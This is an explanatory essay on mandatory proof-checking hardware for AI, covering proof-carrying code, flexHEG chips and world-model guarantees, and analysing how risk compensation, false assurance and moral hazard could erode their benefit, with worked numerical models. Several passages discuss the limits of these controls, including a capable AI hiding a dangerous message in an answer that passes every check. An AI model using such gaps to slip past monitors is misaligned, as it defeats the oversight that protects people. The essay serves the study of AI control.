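# Risk compensation and false assurance under mandatory proof-checking hardware for AI

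## What proof-checking hardware would do, and how people respond to protection

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed kind of chip or machine that would run a program, or carry out an action, only if given a valid mathematical proof that the program or action meets a stated rule. The idea comes from AI safety research. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who heads Beneficial AI Research, proposed requiring every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs nothing without such a proof. No law or treaty imposes this mandate, so any judgement of its effects has to rely on models, analogies with older safety technologies and the incentives that AI developers face now.

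The analogies matter because people often behave differently when something protects them. A developer that trusts the hardware to contain an AI system may release a system it would otherwise have held back, and a government may allow the release for the same reason. Whether that would happen depends partly on what the hardware does.

### One program, from rule to chip

Suppose a data centre needs a program to handle remote logins. Tegmark and Omohundro mention computer access as a case where the rule is easy to write down formally: nobody gets in without valid credentials. A person turns that into a specification, the formal statement of what the program must or must not do:

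*For every input x: if the program grants access on x, then x contains a valid credential.*

A proof covers every possible input, including the ones nobody thought of, while a tester can try a million inputs and still miss the one that lets an intruder in.

An AI system then writes the program and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. Both go to a checker, a small piece of software that tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. The chip runs the program only if every step holds. A rejected program isn't necessarily dangerous, since a sound login program is also blocked if its proof contains an error. Acceptance shows only that the program meets the specification, so an accepted login program will still admit a thief with a stolen password.

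Under the plan in *Provably safe systems*, humans control the specification, and AI helps them make it complete. AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program or understand what it wrote.

The core of proof-checking hardware is proof-carrying code, a technique that the computer scientist George Necula developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. In the procedure that *Proof-Carrying Code* describes, the owner of the receiving computer first publishes a safety policy. The sender and receiver then independently derive a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program's text. If the formula is true, the program is guaranteed to obey the policy. For instance, where the program reads from memory, the formula includes the requirement that the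 address be one it may read. The sender has to prove the formula, and the receiver checks the proof against its own copy of the formula. The program can then run any number of times at full speed, with no further checks.

Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and in the few cases where an altered pair still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The receiver therefore doesn't need a signature or any trust in the sender, which makes the technique attractive for code from an AI that nobody fully trusts.

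Necula's own policies were modest, covering things like which parts of memory a program may touch, and he applied them to short routines that added up a list or filtered network traffic. Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea from programs to actions. Their "provable contract" is a formal rule that secure hardware enforces before anything happens in the physical world. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* describes the contract as a gatekeeper. An AI system proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action satisfies the contract, and the action goes ahead if and only if the proof passes. A DNA synthesis machine under such a contract would make nothing without a proof of safety. Similar contracts on design software, data-centre chips and drones would add more points at which a bioterrorist plot could be stopped.

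Rules need revising, so meta-contracts constrain how anyone may create or change a contract. One might set the voting procedure for amending the DNA machine's rule. Another might require all contracts to obey local law, and Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a top-level one that encodes basic human values. The people who can vote to change a contract therefore decide how strict its protection is.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the powerful programs that pass the check to be neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, because they look too messy inside to prove much about. They would use neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then have other tools rewrite those algorithms as ordinary, provable code. If nobody manages the rewriting, an opaque system could still propose actions and supply a proof for each one. A mandate could therefore be strict and exclude most current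 AI from the hardware, or be looser and let it run while checking what it tries to do.

### Cheap to check, hard to find

Proof-checking hardware depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of *k* symbols gives *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*. The number of candidates therefore grows exponentially with length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark (2023), in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack: the needle is easy to recognise once you hold it. Checkers can also be short enough for a person to read in full. For Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, the paper cites one of 300 lines of Python and Omohundro's essay cites another of 708.

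Proofs were also easier to check than to produce in the early experiments. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, found that the proof that came with a network filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, and had to be checked only once. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

Breaking a proof into parts can make it much easier to find. If a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has to cover 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion. Splitting the task into two independent halves of 20 choices each leaves 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ possibilities, about two million. Good programmers already build large programs out of small pieces that they can reason about separately, and Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would learn to do the same with proofs. In 2023 they wrote that fully automated code-verifying AI strong enough for their plan did not yet exist.

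On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the proof AI-written. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge made it with Anthropic's model Claude over months of expert-guided work, and versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

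Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. People will come to understand the argument later. This may be the best demonstration that people can rely on a proof they have not read.

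Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's trusted core and in other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness, and two of those were used in the Riemann check.

AI is also getting better at writing software with proofs, though progress is somewhat uneven. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, found that GPT-5.4 could write code with a valid proof for 95.0% of 423 specifications. The model worked step by step, with up to 50 calls per specification and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library. Whole codebases are harder, because a change in one file can break proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing and proving 43 multi-part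 software projects, and the best agent as of August 2026 completed 27. Newer models would probably do better.

A typical specification in Ye and colleagues' collection requires a newly opened bank account to have a balance of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro gave "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement, and faster theorem-proving does not turn that into a formula.

### The nearest engineering proposal

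Engineers have not designed a complete chip that requires proofs of safe behaviour. The closest design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor what goes into and out of the AI chip. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure would wipe the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

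The guarantee processor mainly produces trustworthy statements about computing use. Suppose two rivals have agreed not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. Each guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the work its chip has done, and other processors add up the receipts and turn the total into a single claim that the model took less computation than the limit. The rival can verify this claim without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model. The owner, or a group of governments, could also load rules onto the device, which would then block computations that break them.

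A flexHEG can establish that a training run stayed under its limit, or that a developer ran a particular safety test, without proving that the finished model will behave safely. The guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs, so somebody could in principle load a rule that demands such a proof, but the design does not require one.

The original idea was closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's. David Dalrymple, who conceived the flexHEG, wanted the device to enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, with no bugs and no need to report to any authority. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) still describes a secure processor that blocks any code its policies have not approved and receives new policies as often as every ten minutes. But Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that fully automatic checking on the device was unlikely to be feasible, at least in early versions.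 Many safety properties of advanced AI are not defined precisely enough for a chip to test. A chip also cannot detect intent, because searching for a weakness in a computer system looks the same whether the person running the search means to repair the weakness or exploit it.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which would probably mean adding parts to existing chips. They estimated that a version built into the chip itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, after a manufacturer starts serious work, to displace unprotected chips in the most advanced AI development. Proof-checking hardware would presumably take at least as long. During those years, protected and unprotected machines would run side by side, and people might already be making decisions based on the protection they expect.

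### Drug approval and the laws of physics

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to drug regulation. Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it has to satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. Under their policy, a company would also have to show that a potentially harmful AI system meets standards before deploying it, but hardware would enforce the requirement. Drug regulation leads companies to spend heavily on clinical trials, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect an AI mandate to lead companies to spend heavily on safety research. This is the opposite of the worry that protection makes people careless. The expectation is reasonable, because a company that cannot run its product without a proof will pay for one, but it doesn't cover what the company does after it has the proof.

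The comparison with drug approval is looser than it looks. Approval rests on statistics from a limited number of patients, and everyone involved knows that side effects will occur at some rate. Tegmark drew on this in the talk when he argued that advanced AI without at least "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, as an untested drug is. Such a bound still leaves a known amount of risk. The paper's central claim is far stronger, that companies would comply with a provable contract because violating one is "provably physically impossible". It likens code that breaks the rules on such hardware to a perpetual motion machine.

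The central argument is sound. Even an AI system that outwits every human supervisor cannot make a correct checker accept a false proof. The proposal also describes what physical security would require, including precise formal models of the hardware, the attacker's abilities and the outcomes to avoid.

The paper describes a violation of the contract as impossible, but in the talk a few months later Tegmark made a stronger claim, speaking of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". A contract prevents a given harm only if it is written to rule that harm out and if the world model, the formal description of the surroundings, is accurate in the relevant respects. An official who believes the stronger claim has a reason to relax that the paper's claim does not provide.

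### Three reasons to take more risk

A protected person might take more risk for several different reasons, which writers on safety measures often treat as one. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, for example, uses "moral hazard" as another name for risk compensation. The difference matters for a mandate because the remedies differ.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer, or seem safer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines it as occurring when a behaviour that lowers the odds of a bad event leads to another behaviour that raises them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people stood closer to someone who was wearing a mask. The second behaviour need not cancel out the first, and in the mask case the compensation was "at best partial". Risk homeostasis is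 the separate and much stronger hypothesis that people prefer a fixed level of danger and adjust their conduct until they return to it.

The net effect of the two behaviours can be hard to determine, even with good data. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. The study could not determine whether transmission rose or fell as a result.

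Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. A traveller who has bought full damage cover for a rented car may squeeze it into a parking space they would never try with their own. They know the car could get scratched, and the cover does not make that less likely, but someone else will pay for the repair.

False assurance means believing that a protection covers more, or works better, than it does. The medical screening paper gives the example of a search engine that offers to watch its users' queries for early signs of disease. Someone with a worrying symptom might put off seeing a doctor because they assume the service would have alerted them, although they never searched for the symptom. That person could end up worse off even if the service worked exactly as designed. In one of the paper's examples, only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before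 a diagnosis, so for most people the service would have had no relevant searches to analyze.

Risk compensation, false assurance and moral hazard could all operate at once under a mandate. For example, a hospital group might let an AI agent order drugs without human approval because the agent runs on proof-checking hardware. The certificate records the passed proof, its specification and its assumptions. If the managers withdraw the agent once they are shown exactly what the certificate covers, false assurance was at work. If they keep it because the proof does rule out the errors they used to fear, they are compensating for a real gain in safety, perhaps sensibly. If they would withdraw it only on learning that the hospital, rather than its patients or insurers, would bear the losses from every mistake, the problem is moral hazard, which teaching them about proofs would not fix.

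The hospital's exposure changes, meaning how much AI it uses, how capable that AI is and how much people allow it to do. A mandate could raise exposure across an economy in the same way, as developers release stronger systems and governments permit them in more places. Exposure may rise because the protection works, in which case the extra use brings benefits to set against the extra risk. It may also rise because people believe the protection works better than it does. The size of the increase then does not depend on how much safety the hardware provides, and the added risk can exceed the risk the hardware removes without anyone having chosen that outcome.

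## Check what a passed proof guarantees

A certificate supports only the claim that the AI system will keep to its specification if its surroundings behave as the world model describes and the checking hardware works as designed. Anyone deciding how far to rely on a certificate has to examine both conditions, and whether the specification covers the harms they are worried about.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which a powerful AI system never acts on the world directly. A verifier must first establish that each output satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model. Proof-checking hardware would be one way to enforce the verifier's result.

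The design needs a world model because most harm happens outside the computer. The login rule discussed earlier concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, so proving it doesn't require describing anything outside the program. But to prove an outcome such as "No thief reads the patients' files", someone has to describe how thieves get passwords.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the scale runs from no model, through an opaque simulator learned from data, to a model with a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. For specifications, it runs from none to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context, which nobody has. The login rule would sit near the middle, among hand-written rules for limited properties. Two systems with valid certificates can therefore offer very different protection.

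A proof may also establish less than the word suggests. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of guarantee. One proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time. Another might show that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C while it is in use. A chip could accept either, though the second allows the failure to happen in one deployment out of a hundred. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate of the risk would become reliable if the computation ran for long enough, so the reader may not know how good the current estimate is.

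### Which harms the specification names

Advocates have described at least three rules for a DNA synthesis machine, and each could lead to a certificate that a newspaper would summarise as "provably safe".

| The proof shows that | For this to mean safety |
|---|---|
| the sequence is on an approved list | a biosafety board must have judged every sequence on the list correctly |
| the sequence is not one of certain pathogens | the list of pathogens must include all the ones that matter |
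| the risk of harmful use is below a stated limit | the model that links molecules to disease must be accurate |

The difference between these rules caused much of the dispute over whether the idea is feasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds interpreted Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for a machine that proves DNA safe for humans, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He still supports formal methods as one approach among several, and he maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users.

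Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had never meant the hardware to determine whether a sequence is dangerous. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the hardware would ensure that a rogue AI could not make anything else. This is a good answer on feasibility, but it narrows the guarantee. The proof shows only that a sequence is on the board's list, so if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it with a valid certificate. The critics were still responding to a real proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues include the more ambitious version among their examples, with an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below a limit.

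A specification can also fail because a capable system searches for the best option the rule allows. "Harm" is hard to define, so engineers often substitute something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the hospital's drug-ordering agent must keep each drug under a maximum dose, and its developer has trained it to shorten hospital stays. It might find combinations in which every dose is within its limit but the mixture is harmful. A more capable agent would probably find more of them. A specification that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor, even though both pass the same check.

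Ammann replies that the specification doesn't have to capture human values, because it can define situations that the system must never enter and draw those boundaries cautiously. Ammann adds that AI tools could look for surprising cases that a draft rule permits, and that outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, which they cannot easily do with whatever values a neural network has picked up in training. That last advantage would hold even for a mediocre specification.

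But Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally defined. Ammann considers power grids, supply chains and some research processes a better fit, since they are scientifically understood and not too chaotic. Commenting on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important.

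This mismatch may be tolerable in a research programme, since good control software for a power grid is worth having by itself. It is a bigger problem for a mandate covering all powerful chips, because many of them run language models. The certificates for those chips would presumably cover narrower matters, such as who may use the chip or how much computing a job takes. A minister who heard that every advanced chip now "requires a safety proof" could easily assume the proof covered more than that.

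### Whether the world model contains the real routes to harm

The best-known case against relying on such proofs is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal verification tool on the onboard software to make sure that it would run as designed, without failing because of bugs. This did not prove that the spacecraft would land, or even that its computer would not fail because of a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless code would still leave about 80% of that risk.

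Dickson argues more broadly that proofs are about symbols, and that the descriptions of the world they rely on are simplified and uncertain. The most serious AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are especially hard to describe. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, which was near the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the starting state of everything that matters. Dickson concludes that guarantees about AI in the physical world would at best concern rough approximations over short periods.

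Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be inexact and still be reliable. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be true without giving an exact temperature, and it may be all a safety proof requires. Engineers would also need much less data about the starting state.

This is called a sound over-approximation. Let *R* be the set of things that can really happen, and *M* the set of things that the model allows. Suppose that:

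1. every member of *R* is also in *M*, and
2. everything in *M* is safe.

A passed proof establishes that everything the model allows is safe. If the model also includes everything that can really happen, then everything that can really happen is safe, however crude the model is. But the claim that the model includes all of this is about the world, and people have to support it with experiments and expert judgement.

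A larger *M* makes the first statement easier to defend, but it also makes the system reject more harmless things. Ammann gives the example of a virus. Instead of simulating a whole body for years, scientists could model how each protein in the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions could help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. The test would also block some useful gene therapies. It is much more manageable than the simulation Dickson had in mind, but its guarantee covers only infection in humans and not, for example, a disease of livestock.

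In his comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous over-approximations of this kind are feasible, and described the programme as "vaporware". It is easy to write a model that is certainly true if it can be so cautious that it forbids nearly everything. A non-vacuous model must also let a hospital or a laboratory get its work done, which is much harder to achieve. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair, since the framework was less than a year old and funded projects to test it were under way.

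In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing the threats directly and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Someone reading a certificate can then ask for the evidence behind each assumption, but stating an assumption explicitly doesn't make it more likely to be true.

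Omohundro's main reply to the sceptics is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, instead of having to prove things about existing ones. Chip designers already do this by following design rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. Hatfield-Dodds says that the internal numbers of neural networks are "completely intractable to reason about", and Omohundro agrees that this is probably true of the large models of interest, so the gatekeeper is designed to check proofs about proposed actions and not about the network itself. The reply is convincing for chips, locks and login programs, but less so for a hospital, because its patients are not designed systems.

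Recent progress in AI has supported both sides. Omohundro expected AI to become very good at proofs soon, and it did, most clearly with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether he was right about those, because mathematicians already had an exact formal statement of the hypothesis, and nobody has one for the safety of a hospital ward.

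People's behaviour is particularly awkward to model because it may change in response to the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about testing. A self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, but that result might stop being valid if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. The same can happen to a proof. Suppose the world model for the drug-ordering agent assumes that a pharmacist reviews unusual orders. The hospital sees the certificate, decides that the pharmacist is no longer necessary and cuts the post. The proof is still valid, but the certificate has helped to make one of its assumptions false.

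As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to hold for a whole range of human behaviour. The developer would then have to prove the drug-ordering agent safe whether or not anyone reviews its orders. Such a proof would be harder to find and the agent could do less, but the hospital could cut the reviewer's post without invalidating the proof. The reader of any other certificate should find out which human safeguards the world model relies on, and whether anyone plans to remove them.

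Critics also worry that a very intelligent system could cause harm through the people who read its answers, by hiding a dangerous message in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a further proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, it would have 1,001 options, including declining, and could convey about ten bits (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97). A commenter asked how much economically valuable work could meet such a condition. Probably only a small part could, since tasks like writing a treatment plan, unlike finding a number's prime factors, have more than one acceptable answer.

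### What the machine and its cryptography take for granted

Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret changes. Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, such as the flexHEG, to tie the certificate to a particular system. The buyer then relies on the hardware and the cryptography as well as the proof.

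Dalrymple and colleagues note that physical assumptions have failed before, when attackers compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the underlying hardware. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose extending the proofs to the physics of the sensors and processors. Omohundro adds that a security proof always concerns some class of attacker. Proofs about the software are enough if attackers can only send data through the intended channels, but the proof also needs a model of the device if they can handle it. A certificate should therefore specify which attackers it covers.

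Cryptographic assumptions can fail in a different way, without anyone touching the machine. A digital signature shows that a certificate came from a particular device and that nobody has altered it since. The argument for trusting a signature usually has this form:

*If nobody can solve problem P in a practical amount of time, then nobody can forge this signature.*

Mathematicians can prove the whole sentence, but for the signatures in common use, they have not proved that P is hard. They believe it is because many clever people have tried to solve P and failed.

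On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the models found them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are newer, rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

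No proof-checking hardware exists that could be affected, but if a chip's signatures depended on a problem that turned out to be easy, the sentence above would still be true and every step in its proof would still be correct. A checker that accepted the proof in November would accept it again in December, but the proof would no longer give anyone a reason to trust the signatures. In a sense, the chip would not have changed, since the problem was always easy and people had only lacked a way to solve it.

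The weaknesses announced in December may not be that severe for any particular scheme. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish critical systems sooner.

The post-quantum standards may also be revised. Separately, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the attack is nowhere near practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few, and older attacks need vastly less computation. But the result means that scaling up such schemes in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends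 continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly.

A signature scheme is harder to replace quickly when it is part of a chip. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency now treats being able to replace cryptography as at least as important as the cryptography's strength. The agency told organisations to identify equipment that they cannot patch. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If a signature scheme were fixed permanently in the first chips with built-in guarantees, it would have to remain sound at least until such chips displaced unprotected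 ones. A chip that can accept new schemes avoids this problem, but its users then have to trust whoever approves the updates.

### How long the guarantee holds

Small errors in a world model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps. The system will then keep to its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

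(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each step lasts an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000. The probability is then at least 0.9999²⁴, or about 99.8%, over a day, 93% over 30 days, and 42% over a year. These are minimums, and a year's operation might well be much safer than that, since the model can be wrong in ways that do no harm. But the proof and the error rate together guarantee only 42%, and a person who saw the one-day figure would probably not expect the guarantee to fall so far over a year.

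One remedy is to approve a system for a limited time and have it shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes again. Ammann considers short guarantees useful for this reason, and describes a design that needs only a very short one. An advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the system, while a simpler, more cautious controller stands by. Before each step, the verifier checks that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the system is about to reach a state where it couldn't, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The proof about the advanced controller has to look only a couple of steps ahead.

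This works well if a good backup exists. A power station can often reduce its output, and a self-driving car can pull over. The backup is less clear for an AI system that has just published something or given a person bad advice.

Ammann would also add a runtime monitor, which compares what the system observes with what the world model predicted and switches to a more conservative backup mode if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but objects that a true guarantee would make it unnecessary. He is right about an unconditional guarantee, but Ammann's depends on the world model being accurate, and the monitor is there to detect when it isn't. The monitor helps only if the error shows up in something it measures, early enough for the backup to act. For example, a sensor on the drug cabinet would not reveal that a mathematician had found a way to forge certificates.

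The guarantee may also lapse as AI improves. Ammann says the approach is meant for systems that are too dangerous to use directly but unable to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A certificate issued under that assumption could not simply carry over to a much stronger model. The December findings show AI overturning an assumption that security engineers had treated as settled, though they concern mathematics rather than physics.

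### How much of the harm the proof covers

The gaps in a guarantee can matter more than the strength of the proof, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a certificate covers routes that account for 80% of the expected harm from an AI system, and the protection cuts the harm from those routes by 99%. The other 20% is unaffected. If people go on using the system exactly as before, the remaining harm, as a share of the original, is

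0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208.

Someone who plans around the claim that the system is "99% safer" will assume an expected harm of 0.01, but the real figure is almost 21 times that. The protection is still valuable, since it removes 79.2% of the expected harm, and few safety measures do as well.

In general, if the proof covers a share *c* of the expected harm and removes a fraction *e* of what it covers, the share of harm that remains is (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *e*). In this example, raising *e* from 99% to 99.99% would lower the result only from 0.208 to about 0.200. Raising *c* from 80% to 90%, with *e* still at 99%, would lower it to 0.109. Regulators should therefore usually ask for wider coverage before a stronger proof.

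The share of harm that the guarantee does not cover includes any harm from unregulated equipment, harm that the specification leaves out, and harm by routes missing from the world model.

The 80% is the hardest number to obtain. It can't come from the proof, because it depends on how much harm happens in ways the proof doesn't describe. Somebody has to estimate it from accident records, threat assessments and expert opinion, the ordinary, fallible methods that people hoped a proof would replace. If the true coverage were 60%, the certificate would look the same, but the remaining harm would be 0.406, nearly twice as much.

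## Calculate how much added risk-taking would cancel the gain

A protection stops reducing harm once people have expanded the activity enough to use up the gain. Suppose it cuts the expected harm from each unit of exposure to a fraction *r* of what it was, and exposure then grows to *g* times its old level. Total expected harm, as a multiple of the old harm, is

*g* × *r*.

The protection breaks even when this equals 1, so exposure has to grow to 1/*r* times its old level to cancel the gain.

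For the certificate that covered 80% of the expected harm, *r* was 0.208, and 1/0.208 is about 4.8. A hospital group that used its drug-ordering agent in 10 wards could therefore extend it to 48 before expected harm returned to its original level. If it stopped at 20 wards, expected harm would be about 42% of the original level, although twice as many patients would depend on the agent.

The offset measures how much of the gain the expansion has used up. If nobody changes their behaviour, the protection removes a share 1 − *r* of the old harm. The expansion adds back *gr* − *r*. Dividing the harm added back by the harm removed gives

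offset = *r*(*g* − 1) / (1 − *r*).

At 20 wards the offset is 0.26, so the group has given up about a quarter of the safety it could have had. Weak protections are much easier to cancel than strong ones:

| Harm left per unit of exposure (*r*) | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain | Offset if exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 |
| 0.406 | 2.5 times | 0.68 |
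| 0.208 | 4.8 times | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 0.01 |

The value 0.406 applies if the same certificate actually covers only 60% of the harm. Only growth that the protection causes counts towards *g*. If the hospital group would have doubled its use of the agent anyway, the doubling is not an offset.

The danger is much greater when people believe *r* is lower than it is. Suppose the hospital group thinks the agent is "99% safer", so that *r* is 0.01, and expands until the risk seems as high as before. Risk homeostasis, which *Alignment Backfire* (2026) traces to work by Wilde in 1982, predicts this response. The group would expand 100-fold, to 1,000 wards. With the true *r* of 0.208, expected harm would be 20.8 times what it was before the protection was installed.

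Wider coverage raises the break-even point much more than a stronger proof does. If the proof covered 90% of the harm, exposure could grow to 9.2 times its original level before cancelling the gain. With a perfect proof that still covered 80%, the limit would be 5 times.

The rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure, which is reasonable for extra wards but less so for extra capability. If harm grew with the square of exposure, the gain would be gone once exposure reached √(1/0.208), or about 2.2 times its old level. The rule also leaves out benefits, so it misses that a hospital that loses the safety gain by expanding to 48 wards may have helped many more patients.

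### A developer that decides how much to deploy

A regulator can use the break-even rule to calculate how much expansion would be too much, but not to predict how much will occur. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of how much an AI developer would choose to expand. It has only one developer, so it leaves out races between rivals.

People outside the developer first determine the level of safety, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

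*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*).

Plenty of AI is harmless, so *C* = 0 stands for the most capable deployment that still poses no risk, where survival is certain. Above that level, more capability lowers the probability of survival and more safety raises it.

The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't. Here *k* is the value the developer places on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe. A unit of *C* is whatever increase in capability is worth one unit of value to the developer. Its expected payoff is therefore

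e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

To find the best *C*, take the derivative with respect to *C* and set it to zero:

e^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives

*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is no greater than *k*, the developer deploys nothing risky at all.

Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The developer chooses *C* = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. A new safety measure then doubles *S* to 4. If the developer kept *C* at 1, survival would rise to e^(−1/4), or 78%. But the developer's best choice is now *C* = 3, so survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47%. Catastrophe becomes more likely even though the safety measure works and the developer understands it perfectly.

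The offset here is the fall in survival due to the developer's response, divided by the rise it would have had without one:

(78% − 47%) / (78% − 61%) ≈ 1.8.

By its own standards, the developer chose well. Its expected payoff was 1.21 at the start, would have been 1.56 with the safer system and the old *C*, and is 1.89 with the new *C*. It used the extra safety to gain capability, but a person who cares only about survival would have preferred that it keep the old *C*.

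The developer adds capability until a little more would raise its payoff from survival by the same percentage as it would lower the probability of survival. A small increase in *C* raises the payoff by a fraction 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit and lowers the probability by a fraction 1/*S* per unit. When *S* doubles, *C* + *k* must also double, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* triples from 1 to 3, so capability grows by a larger factor than safety.

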